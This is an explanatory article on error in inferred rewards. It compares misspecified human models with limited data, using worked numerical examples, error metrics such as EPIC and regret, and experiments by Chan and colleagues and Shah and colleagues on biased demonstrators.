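# Wrong human models versus limited data: experiments on error in inferred rewards

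## Two sources of error in an inferred reward, and how to measure them

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The "reward" is a number attached to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person wants more. AI researchers took up the task because few people can write down such numbers for a job like driving a car, and any mistakes in the reward carry over into the behaviour of a machine that pursues it. In reward inference, a program (the learner) observes someone at work, or asks which of two results they prefer, and computes the reward that best accounts for those choices. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, this is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to behaviour.

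To infer a reward from a person's behaviour, a learner needs a human model as well as observations. A human model is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student plans sensibly apart from random mistakes cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. The student actually underestimated the work, and a learner can infer this only if its human model allows for that bias.

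An inferred reward can be wrong because the human model is false or because the learner has too few observations. Better psychology would reduce the first error and more observations would reduce the second, so it matters which is larger.

### From behaviour to reward and back

Most of the experiments use a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a task that unfolds step by step. It has a set of states (such as the squares of a grid), a set of actions (the moves), and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a starting state, a reward for each step, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the discounted reward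 a person can expect from taking it and acting well afterwards. The planner is the procedure, rational or biased, that turns a reward into a policy.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating nearly all the evidence a learner might use as a person's choice from a choice set, where the person tends to pick options with high reward. In a comparison, the choice set is the two items shown. In a demonstration, it is every route the person could have taken, and the learner has to guess this set and may guess wrongly. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person could have let it carry on.

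The usual way to make "tends to" exact is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here C is the choice set, r(c) is the reward of option c, and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. In a task with many steps, the same formula applies to each action, with the action's value in place of r(c).

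With only two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}$$

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward. With β = 1, a difference of 1 means that the person picks the better item 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The log-odds of the choice, ln(P/(1−P)), equal β times the reward difference. If β is 1 and the model is true, the log-odds equal the reward difference, so the learner can calculate it from the frequency of choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states this identity as a formal proposition. Reward models, the neural networks that developers train on human judgements to score text, are based on the same idea. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes their training as logistic regression on reward differences,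 and treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

The learner infers a reward by inverting the formula. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A maximum-likelihood learner keeps only the candidate that makes the observed choices most probable. Both learners use the human model to calculate the probability of the choices, and neither tests whether that model is correct.

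### Four errors, one of which more data removes

Misspecification error is the error caused by a false human model, and it remains however much data the learner has. Skalse and Abate (2024) define it precisely in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Let R\* be the true reward, g the person's real planner, and f the learner's human model. With unlimited data, the learner sees the behaviour g(R\*) and infers a reward R′ that would have produced the same behaviour if the human model had been true, so f(R′) = g(R\*). The misspecification error is the gap between R′ and R\*. Their theorems suggest that a very mild fault in the model can cause a very large error. However, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove under a further assumption that the squared error in the reward is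 at most proportional to the error in the model.

A false human model can also be harmless. In the Boltzmann formula, β and r appear only as a product, so a learner that assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 0.5 infers a reward half the true size but still ranks the options correctly.

Sampling error comes from having finitely many observations, and it shrinks as more are added. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters with enough data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) surveys the long literature on this result.

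Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the reward that remains even with a correct human model and unlimited data of the given kind, because several rewards predict the same behaviour. For example, someone who always takes the best route would still take it if all rewards were doubled. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined. They found that noisy comparisons can leave less ambiguity than perfect ones. A person who never errs reveals only the order of the options, but if a person's errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, how often they err also reveals how far apart the options are. This depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as they point out.

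Ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decisions, but it can become harmful when the machine moves to a new setting. The same work proves that, for rewards that depend on the next state, a change in the transition probabilities can leave the learned reward almost unconstrained wherever they changed. Data of a different kind, or from several environments, can narrow the ambiguity, but more of the same data cannot.

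Approximation error comes from inexact computation, such as using a neural network in place of an exact planner. Shah and colleagues found that learning a demonstrator's bias improved the inferred reward somewhat, but that switching from an exact planner to a neural one worsened it by far more. A better algorithm or more computation can reduce this error, while further observation of the person does little to reduce it.

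Only sampling error disappears as more data of the same kind accumulate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever fully remove ambiguity or misspecification outside very narrow domains.

Learning the human model from the same behaviour as the reward requires some assumption about the person that behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that with no restriction on the human model, or planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

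### A worked example: bias against sampling error

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, people compare two answers, A and B, many times. A is truly better by 0.2 on the log-odds scale, so an unbiased judge would pick it 55% of the time. But the judges share a bias of 0.5 in favour of B, perhaps because B is longer. The log-odds of their choosing A are therefore 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and A wins only 42.6% of the comparisons. A learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and no bias term converges on a reward difference of −0.3 between A and B. Its misspecification error is 0.5, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

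The size of the sampling error follows from two facts. If A wins each comparison with probability p, the share of wins in n independent comparisons has variance p(1−p)/n. And near p, a small change in that share moves the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives 1/(n·p(1−p)), so the standard error of the estimated log-odds is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

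For p = 0.426, the standard error is about 2.02/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The table shows how the error changes as n grows. The third column gives the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. The last column uses a normal approximation.

| Comparisons | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance that the learner ranks B first |
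|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 cuts the total error only from 0.54 to 0.50, while making the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. Suppose the estimate is −0.3, with the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. After 16 comparisons, the interval runs from −1.29 to 0.69 and contains the true value of 0.2. After 100, it runs from −0.70 to 0.10, which excludes the true value but still allows A to be slightly better. After 10,000, it runs from −0.34 to −0.26, so even an accurate report of the statistical uncertainty would give no indication that A is the better answer.

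When choices are close to even, p(1−p) is about 1/4 and the standard error is about 2/√n. Setting that equal to a bias of size b and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{4}{b^2}$$

Sampling error is larger than the bias until the data reach this number of comparisons. A bias of 0.5 becomes the larger error at about 16 comparisons and a bias of 0.05 at about 1,600, because a bias one tenth the size needs a hundred times the data to exceed the sampling error. The 4 grows when choices are lopsided. If A wins 90% of the time, it becomes about 11, and a bias of 0.5 becomes the larger error at about 44 comparisons.

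The rule is a rough guide. It counts comparisons that bear on one particular difference, but a real dataset spreads its comparisons over many pairs, and a reward model shares information between them. The rule also assumes that judgements are independent and that all judges share the same bias. If judges had different biases that averaged to zero, using more judges would cancel most of the bias.

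The data don't reveal the bias. The fitted model correctly predicts that A wins 42.6% of the time, but a true difference of 0.2 with a bias of 0.5 produces that rate, and so does a true difference of zero with a bias of 0.3. Testing the learner on new comparisons from the same judges would not expose the error either.

With three or more options, the choices may fit no reward at all, which can reveal that the human model is false. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 0.3 on the log-odds scale. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, as *Mind the Gap* notes, but the fit still converges. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when all choices are near even, the fitted reward is a weighted least-squares fit to the human log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. For the cycle, this gives three equal scores if the experimenter asks about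 all pairs equally often. If half the questions concern A and B, and a quarter concern each of the other two pairs, A scores 0.06 above C and C scores 0.06 above B, a ranking produced by the experimenter's choice of questions. The same paper also gives a case in which the fitted model ranks B above A although people would choose A on full consideration, the same reversal as in the two-answer example.

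### Measuring how wrong a reward is

The experiments do not share a yardstick, and an error that looks enormous on one can be nil on another.

The simplest measure is parameter distance, which is the length of the difference between two rewards written as vectors. Hong and colleagues use its square. They prefer it to a measure of performance because someone may later use the reward in an unseen environment, and some environments magnify tiny differences between rewards. But parameter distance has little to do with the behavior a reward produces. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it very far without changing how it ranks policies, while negating a minuscule reward reverses the ranking but barely moves it.

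Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, suits a Bayesian learner. Lower is better. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses it in simulations with 64 candidate rewards. A learner that made no inference and spread its probability evenly over the candidates would score ln 64, or about 4.16, and one with a wrong human model can score worse. In the two-answer example, suppose the learner considers only two candidates, the true one (A better by 0.2) and the false one (B better by 0.3), and starts from even odds, with a log loss of 0.69. If choices occur at their expected frequencies, the log loss is about 0.97 after 16 comparisons, 3.1 after 100 and 310 after 10,000. It grows without limit, while the error in the estimated difference settles at 0.5. Two studies with the same human model and the same bias could therefore report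 very different log losses merely because one collected more data.

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, measured against a stated baseline, usually the best available policy. In the two-answer example, regret is 0.2 each time the learner picks B. If the bias of 0.5 had favoured A instead, the learner would have converged on 0.7, and the regret would be zero even though the parameter distance would still be 0.5.

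Regret is the measure closest to what people care about, but it applies only to the environment in which it is measured. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learner that ranks A first but swaps B and C. If the learner can reach A, it goes there and the mistake causes no regret. If it can't, it goes to C, the worst state. They add that measuring regret normally means training a policy on the inferred reward, so a poor score may reflect failed training, which is part of the approximation error described above, as well as errors in the reward itself.

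Their alternative, EPIC (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two rewards directly. It first strips out potential shaping, which is a bonus for arriving in a state that the machine pays back on leaving, so that it never changes which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two stripped rewards over some chosen spread of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

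$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. Scale has no effect because multiplying a variable by a positive number does not change its correlation with another variable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the same explanation for why EPIC ignores scale, constant shifts and shaping.

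The next table applies all four measures to the three-state case, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The numbers are again illustrative calculations. For log loss, the learner assigns 99% probability to the listed reward and 1% to the true one. For EPIC, the three states count equally.

| Inferred reward for A, B, C | Parameter distance | Log loss | Regret with A reachable | Regret with A unreachable | EPIC distance |
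|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 (wrong scale) | 20.1 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 (B and C swapped) | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 (order reversed) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The reward in the first row has the greatest parameter distance, yet it is the only one that does no damage. Log loss is 4.6 in every row because it depends only on the probability left for the true reward, not on how the other 99% is distributed. That is worse than the score for an even spread over 64 candidates, even though decisions in the first row are perfect. Scale does matter when a machine must weigh the reward against something measured in separate units, such as fuel used or further questions asked.

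Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance caps the regret, but the cap is loose. It is 16K/(1−γ) times the size of the true reward times the distance, where γ is the discount factor and K grows as the transition distribution chosen for EPIC gets further from the transitions the machine actually makes. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600K. A large distance also doesn't guarantee any regret. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the machine does, all policies have the same expected return, so optimizing the wrong reward causes no regret.

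The STARC paper, which Gleave co-wrote, criticizes EPIC further, showing that it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret when regret covers all pairs of policies and not just the optimal ones. STARC distances give both bounds by using the transition probabilities of a particular environment. EPIC deliberately leaves these out so that a comparison made in one environment will remain meaningful in another.

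## Assuming random noise when the person is systematically biased

The Boltzmann-rational model allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer the more reward they lose. But someone who always overrates their chances, or never looks more than a few steps ahead, makes the same mistake every time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that people know how the task works and act optimally apart from decision noise. In 2021, Chan and colleagues measured how much error this assumption causes in the inferred reward when the person is biased, and asked how well a learner could do if it knew the bias.

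The experiments used simulated people because an experimenter can't give a real person a single bias at a chosen strength, and has no independent record of that person's true reward to check the inference against. Asking the person doesn't help much, because the answers may be biased too. A simulated demonstrator has a known reward and exactly one bias, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, some of them probably undiscovered.

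### Each bias changes one part of the Bellman update

A rational planner can find the best policy by value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves the guess by repeating the Bellman update:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big]$$

The planner scores each action a by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state s′ and averaging this sum over the possible next states. It then keeps the highest score. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this formula at a time, using a setting to control the strength of each change.

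| Planner | What changes | New form | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Choice of the best action | Average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value) | Lower β means more random choices |
| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | Each probability raised to the power n, then rescaled | High n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Transition probabilities | Each probability multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaled | Positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier, negative ω bad ones |
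| Loss aversion (prospect bias) | Reward | ln(1 + gain), or −c × ln(1 + loss) | High c makes losses dominate |
| Attention to extremes | Sum of present reward and future value | The larger of r and (1−α)r + αV | Near α = 1, only the best single moment counts |
| Myopic discounting | Discount rate | A lower γ | At γ = 0, only the next reward counts |
| Myopic value iteration | Number of updates | Stop after h updates | Rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
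| Hyperbolic discounting | Form of the discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) | Higher k strengthens the preference for rewards now |

Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. With n = 3, a person with an illusion of control believes the first state has a 99.9% chance. With n = 0.1, they believe it has about a 55% chance, so they think their actions hardly matter. If two outcomes are equally likely and differ in value by 1, an optimist with ω = 3.16 believes the better one has a 96% chance.

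Only the Boltzmann planner acts at random. The others compute a distorted value for each action and then reliably take the action that looks best.

### A known bias can reveal more than rational behaviour

The main test used 20 randomly generated Markov decision processes, each with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount rate of 0.99. Every action led to one of two possible next states. Three of the states gave a reward when the simulated person left them, and each of those rewards had four possible levels, which makes 64 candidate rewards. From every state without a reward, the person produced ten trajectories of 3 steps, ten of 15 and ten of 30. The learner updated its probabilities by exact Bayesian inference, which avoids approximation error. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss. A learner that kept its prior, which gave all the candidates equal probability, would score 4.16.

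In the first set of runs, the learner knew both the type and the strength of the bias. Given enough data, it inferred the reward better from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion. The advantage was larger at 30 steps than at fewer steps. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best result at 30 steps, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

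This result holds for favourable settings, but many others made inference harder, especially the extreme ones. The statistical test favours the biased planners because it compared the rational planner with the best setting of each bias, which the experimenters had picked from the results. The label "illusion of control" is misleading here because the setting that helped most describes someone who badly underestimates their control.

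Rational behaviour is often the same under several rewards, and a bias can help the learner by making behaviour differ between them. Chan and colleagues show this in a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice, where a move goes sideways 20% of the time and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Two cells give rewards of 0 to 4. When one reward is 4, the rational walker takes a detour around the hole to reach it, whether the other is 0 or 1. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is above zero, so the learner can tell from this walker's route whether that reward is zero.

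They also prove that the gap in information can be arbitrarily large. In their simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between an action worth θ, a positive whole number, and an action worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, so even unlimited data would not reveal θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This probability is different for every θ, so a learner that knows it can recover θ exactly.

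However, the proof assumes that the learner knows the whole policy, and a real learner has to estimate it from a finite number of choices. With β = 1, a person with θ = 5 takes the worthless action about 7 times in 1,000, and a person with θ = 6 takes it between 2 and 3 times. Telling these two people apart takes on the order of a thousand choices, so although the noise removes the ambiguity, an estimate from fewer choices will have a large sampling error.

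### A driving task in which rational behaviour says almost nothing

Chan and colleagues repeated the test in a driving simulator. A car has to merge into a right lane with two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. The four candidate rewards differ only in how much weight they put on that speed. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon, then takes the first step and plans again. Horizons of 3 and 5 steps represent myopic drivers, and the longest horizon, 7 steps, represents the most rational one. The learner is always given the correct horizon.

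| Measure | Horizon of 3 steps | Horizon of 5 steps | Horizon of 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalized return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

Information gain is how far the learner's log loss falls below the prior's log loss, which is ln 4, or about 1.386, for four candidates. At horizon 7 the learner gains almost no information, because the driver merges between the two cars regardless of the weight on speed. At horizons 3 and 5, a driver who puts enough weight on speed goes off the road to overtake, while the others merge.

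The figures fit this account closely. If two of the four weights led to overtaking and two to merging, a learner that saw the manoeuvre would be left with two equally likely candidates, and its log loss would be ln 2, or 0.693. If only one weight led to overtaking, the average log loss would be ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. The reported values are 0.690 for horizon 3 and 0.824 for horizon 5. The table therefore measures ambiguity between weights that produce the same manoeuvre. Another recording of the same merge would show the same manoeuvre, so it would not separate those weights, even for the most informative driver.

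The last two rows use a different learner, continuous inverse optimal control, a standard approximate method that returns a single estimate of all the reward weights. Cosine similarity is 1 when the estimate points in the same direction as the true weights. The experimenters started the search at the true weights, which makes the 0.999 at horizon 3 less impressive. The 0.350 at horizon 7 is more striking because the method moved away from the right answer.

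Normalized return is the true reward earned by acting on the estimated reward, scaled so that the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight at constant speed scores 0. The estimate at horizon 7 is poor but still earns 0.856. The horizon-5 estimate earns more than the horizon-3 estimate although it is further from the true reward, so return does not closely track the accuracy of the inferred reward.

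### A false noise model can be worse than no inference

In the second set of runs, the demonstrators kept their biases, but the learner always assumed they were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Inference became far worse in both the random decision processes and the driving task. In some cases the log loss was higher than that of the prior, so the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

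In the grid, for example, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away to consider. The learner assumes that the walker considered both, so it infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though the top one may be worth far more.

With β = 10, a single biased action can leave the learner with a worse estimate than its prior. Suppose the observed action is worth 0.5 less than the alternative under the true reward. The learner then calculates the action's probability under that reward as 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. Under a rival candidate in which the same action is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, the probability is 0.9933. After this one step, a learner that started with a uniform prior over 64 candidates gives the true reward a probability of at most 0.0067. Its log loss is therefore at least 5.0, compared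 with 4.16 under the prior.

The result therefore depends on β. With β = 1, the same step would shift the odds between the two candidates only from 1:1 to about 1.6:1. With β = 0, the learner would treat all behaviour as random and stay at the prior. So for any biased demonstrator, the Boltzmann model does no worse than the prior on average at some β, and the bad result is specific to a noise model with β fixed at 10. The model is still flawed. At β = 0 the learner avoids harm only by learning nothing, and it can't easily find the best β because a person with a consistent bias can look like a very reliable chooser.

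*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes another drawback of treating bias as extra noise in the human feedback used to train language models. When a scenario tends to elicit bias, a single rationality coefficient for that scenario discounts every response to it, including those from people who avoided the bias.

Chan and colleagues then tested models that were only partly wrong. When the learner had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still did much better in many cases than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it assumed the wrong form of myopia, treating a low discount rate as planning only h steps ahead or the reverse. Skalse and Abate later cited these simulations as evidence that a less misspecified model leaves a smaller error in the inferred reward. To do better than it could with a rational demonstrator, the learner still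 needs a precise model of the bias.

This is probably the study's most useful result for someone building a learner. But each demonstrator had only one bias, so nobody had to work out which of several biases was present or how they combined.

### Is a wrong model worse than less data?

Chan and colleagues conclude that the harm from a wrong model is much larger than the variation in performance between the different biases. That variation is between one person and another, so the comparison doesn't show whether a wrong model does more harm than too few observations.

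A learner with no data has only the prior, which scores 4.16. With a correct model, exact Bayesian inference can't do worse than this on average, however short the trajectory. Each step is a choice between two actions, so it yields at most ln 2 nats of information about the reward. The average log loss after three steps is therefore at least 4.16 − 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

| Learner | Average log loss |
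|---|---|
| No data | 4.16 |
| Correct model, 3 steps | Between 2.08 and 4.16 |
| Correct model, 30 steps | Between 0 and 4.16, and no higher than at 3 steps |
| Boltzmann model with β = 10, biased person | Above 4.16 in the worst cases |

In those worst cases, the false model worsens the score more than losing all the data does. It must also worsen the score more than cutting 30 steps to 3 does, because a correct model with three steps still scores 4.16 or better. On this measure, the second comparison comes out the same way as the one Chan and colleagues made.

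The 3-, 15- and 30-step curves add little to the comparison. Chan and colleagues plotted them without printing the values, and all three are for a learner with the correct model. For the false model, they state no trajectory length and give no separate results for the three lengths. The curves therefore can't show whether the damage from the false model grows between 3 and 30 steps, as one would expect when it favours a wrong reward. They also can't show how the two errors compare for biases where the false model still does better than the prior, or how many steps a learner would need before correcting its model helped more than further observation.

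Log loss also makes the false model look worse in this comparison, because the false model's loss has no upper limit, while the loss from ignorance is at most 4.16 here. The study doesn't report regret for the false model, so the gap in reward actually lost in the same runs might be smaller or larger.

With little data, a false model can even be the better choice. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse of the myopic walker: a far-sighted demonstrator who acts optimally, and a learner that assumes a shorter horizon than the true one. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

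$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

Here γ₀ is the true discount rate, and γ̂ is the rate the learner assumes when it infers the reward and acts on it. N is the number of observed state-action pairs, R_max the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at the assumed rate. The first term is due to limited data and shrinks as N grows. The second is due to the wrong horizon, and more data does not reduce it. Assuming a shorter horizon shrinks the first term because it leaves fewer policies to choose from, which reduces overfitting.

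For example, a problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 possible policies, all of which we count here. We set δ to 0.05, R_max to 1 and γ₀ to 0.9, so regret can never exceed 10.

| Observed pairs | Bound with the true rate, 0.9 | Bound with a false rate, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 5,200 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

With fewer than about 5,200 pairs, the false horizon has the better guarantee. The guarantees are upper limits on error, so the actual errors may cross at a very different point. Experiments by Xu and colleagues on four tasks supported the theory. They chose the horizon by cross-validation, testing each candidate on demonstrations held back from the fitting.

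Chan and colleagues could not have found such a benefit, because their learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward and starts from the correct prior. For such a learner, the correct human model gives the lowest expected log loss at any amount of data. The learners that Xu and colleagues studied select a single reward, so they can overfit a short demonstration, and a false but simple assumption can protect them from overfitting.

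## Learning the bias from 8,000 demonstrations instead of assuming it

Chan and colleagues told their learner which bias the demonstrator had, which nobody can do for a real person. Two years earlier, Shah and colleagues had asked whether a learner could infer the bias from behaviour. In the slides for their conference talk, *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, they use an argument from the researcher Paul Christiano to explain why this matters. He argues that a learner that treats mistakes as noise can't outperform the person it watches, because it has no information about how the person went wrong.

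Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward, so the learner needed further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, because people may well have different biases in different kinds of task. They also assumed either that the learner knows the reward in a set of tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

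### A neural network that plans

To learn a planner from data, Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate value iteration. On a grid, a move leads only to a nearby square, so the Bellman update takes the same small weighted sum around every square. A convolution computes these sums by passing one small filter over the whole grid, as image-recognition networks do with pictures. The network then keeps the value of the best action at each square and repeats the process ten times. Training sets the filter weights, which serve as transition probabilities, so a network trained on an overconfident person's behavior can learn to plan as if moves hardly ever went astray.

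Value iteration that stops after ten rounds cannot account for rewards more than ten moves away, but opposite corners of an open 14-by-14 grid are 26 moves apart. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that a network like his can reproduce exact value iteration only if its horizon is long enough, and that he thought his network's horizon was too short.

The network is differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in any weight, or in any reward, would alter the predicted behaviour. Gradient descent can then adjust either of them in small steps until the predictions match what the person did. Write f_θ(W, R) for the behaviour that a network with weights θ predicts in the worlds W under the rewards R, Π for the person's actual behaviour, and L for the mismatch between the two. The learner can solve either of two problems:

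$$\text{learn the planner: } \min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W,R),\,\Pi\big) \qquad\quad \text{infer the rewards: } \min_{R}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W,R),\,\Pi\big)$$

The known-rewards method (Algorithm 1 in the paper) first learns the planner on tasks with known rewards, then freezes the weights and infers the rewards of the remaining tasks.

The optimal-start method (Algorithm 2) works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses it to make a first guess at the person's rewards. Next, it adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Nothing in the formula keeps the network close to optimal, so the method relies on gradient descent settling on a solution near where it started.

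Known rewards are hard to obtain outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximizes expected utility. A person with biases about probability might not value them that way.

### Twelve simulated people on a grid

Shah and colleagues generated random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a non-zero reward and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Of the six basic demonstrators, one was optimal, one was myopic, one overestimated the chance that a move would work, and one underestimated it. The other two were hyperbolic discounters, which give too much weight to immediate rewards. The "naive" one failed to foresee temptation and stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw it and took a longer route around the small reward. Each also had a noisy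 version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, for 12 demonstrators in total.

Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, each a whole policy covering what the person would do from every open square. At least half of each grid was open, so the demonstrations cover at least 784,000 squares. The known-rewards method learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with their rewards, then inferred the rewards of the other 1,000. The optimal-start method received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent.

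The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible true reward. The regret is 100 minus the score. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational people, then used it to infer rewards. These versions assume a human model instead of learning one, but their planning is just as inexact. The table also includes an exact planner that assumes optimality. The table's last column comes from the paper's appendix, and the other two average the appendix's separate results for each demonstrator.

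| Learner | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, known-rewards method | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, optimal-start method | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. But for the noise-free demonstrators, five of whom were biased, the known-rewards method only tied with the assumption of optimality. Its 22.5-point lead over that assumption came entirely from the noisy demonstrators, so most of its gain may have come from learning that people are noisy.

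The best evidence that the model learned more than the amount of noise comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5 for the naive discounter and 98.8 for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 for the Boltzmann assumption. Part of the gain could still come from learning the amount of noise, because heavier discounting shrinks the differences in value between actions, which makes Boltzmann choices more random.

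Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Their whole advantage comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Over the other ten demonstrators, the optimal-start method scores slightly higher, 88.4 to 87.7.

### The best predictor inferred a worthless reward

The second method failed without its optimal start. From a random start, adjusting weights and rewards together gave an average score of 2.6, and alternating between them gave −3.9, while a reward picked at random would score about zero.

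Yet the network whose inferred reward scored 2.6 was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested each learner on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, this network predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the same method with an optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred reward scored 98.1. High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good, but that doesn't explain why the best predictions came with such a low-scoring reward. This happened because the network's learned planner contained information that belonged in the reward.

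Cross-validation worked for Xu and colleagues because the only unknown part of their planner was its horizon. With a planner as flexible as this one, cross-validation would have selected a worthless reward.

### Approximation error against misspecification error

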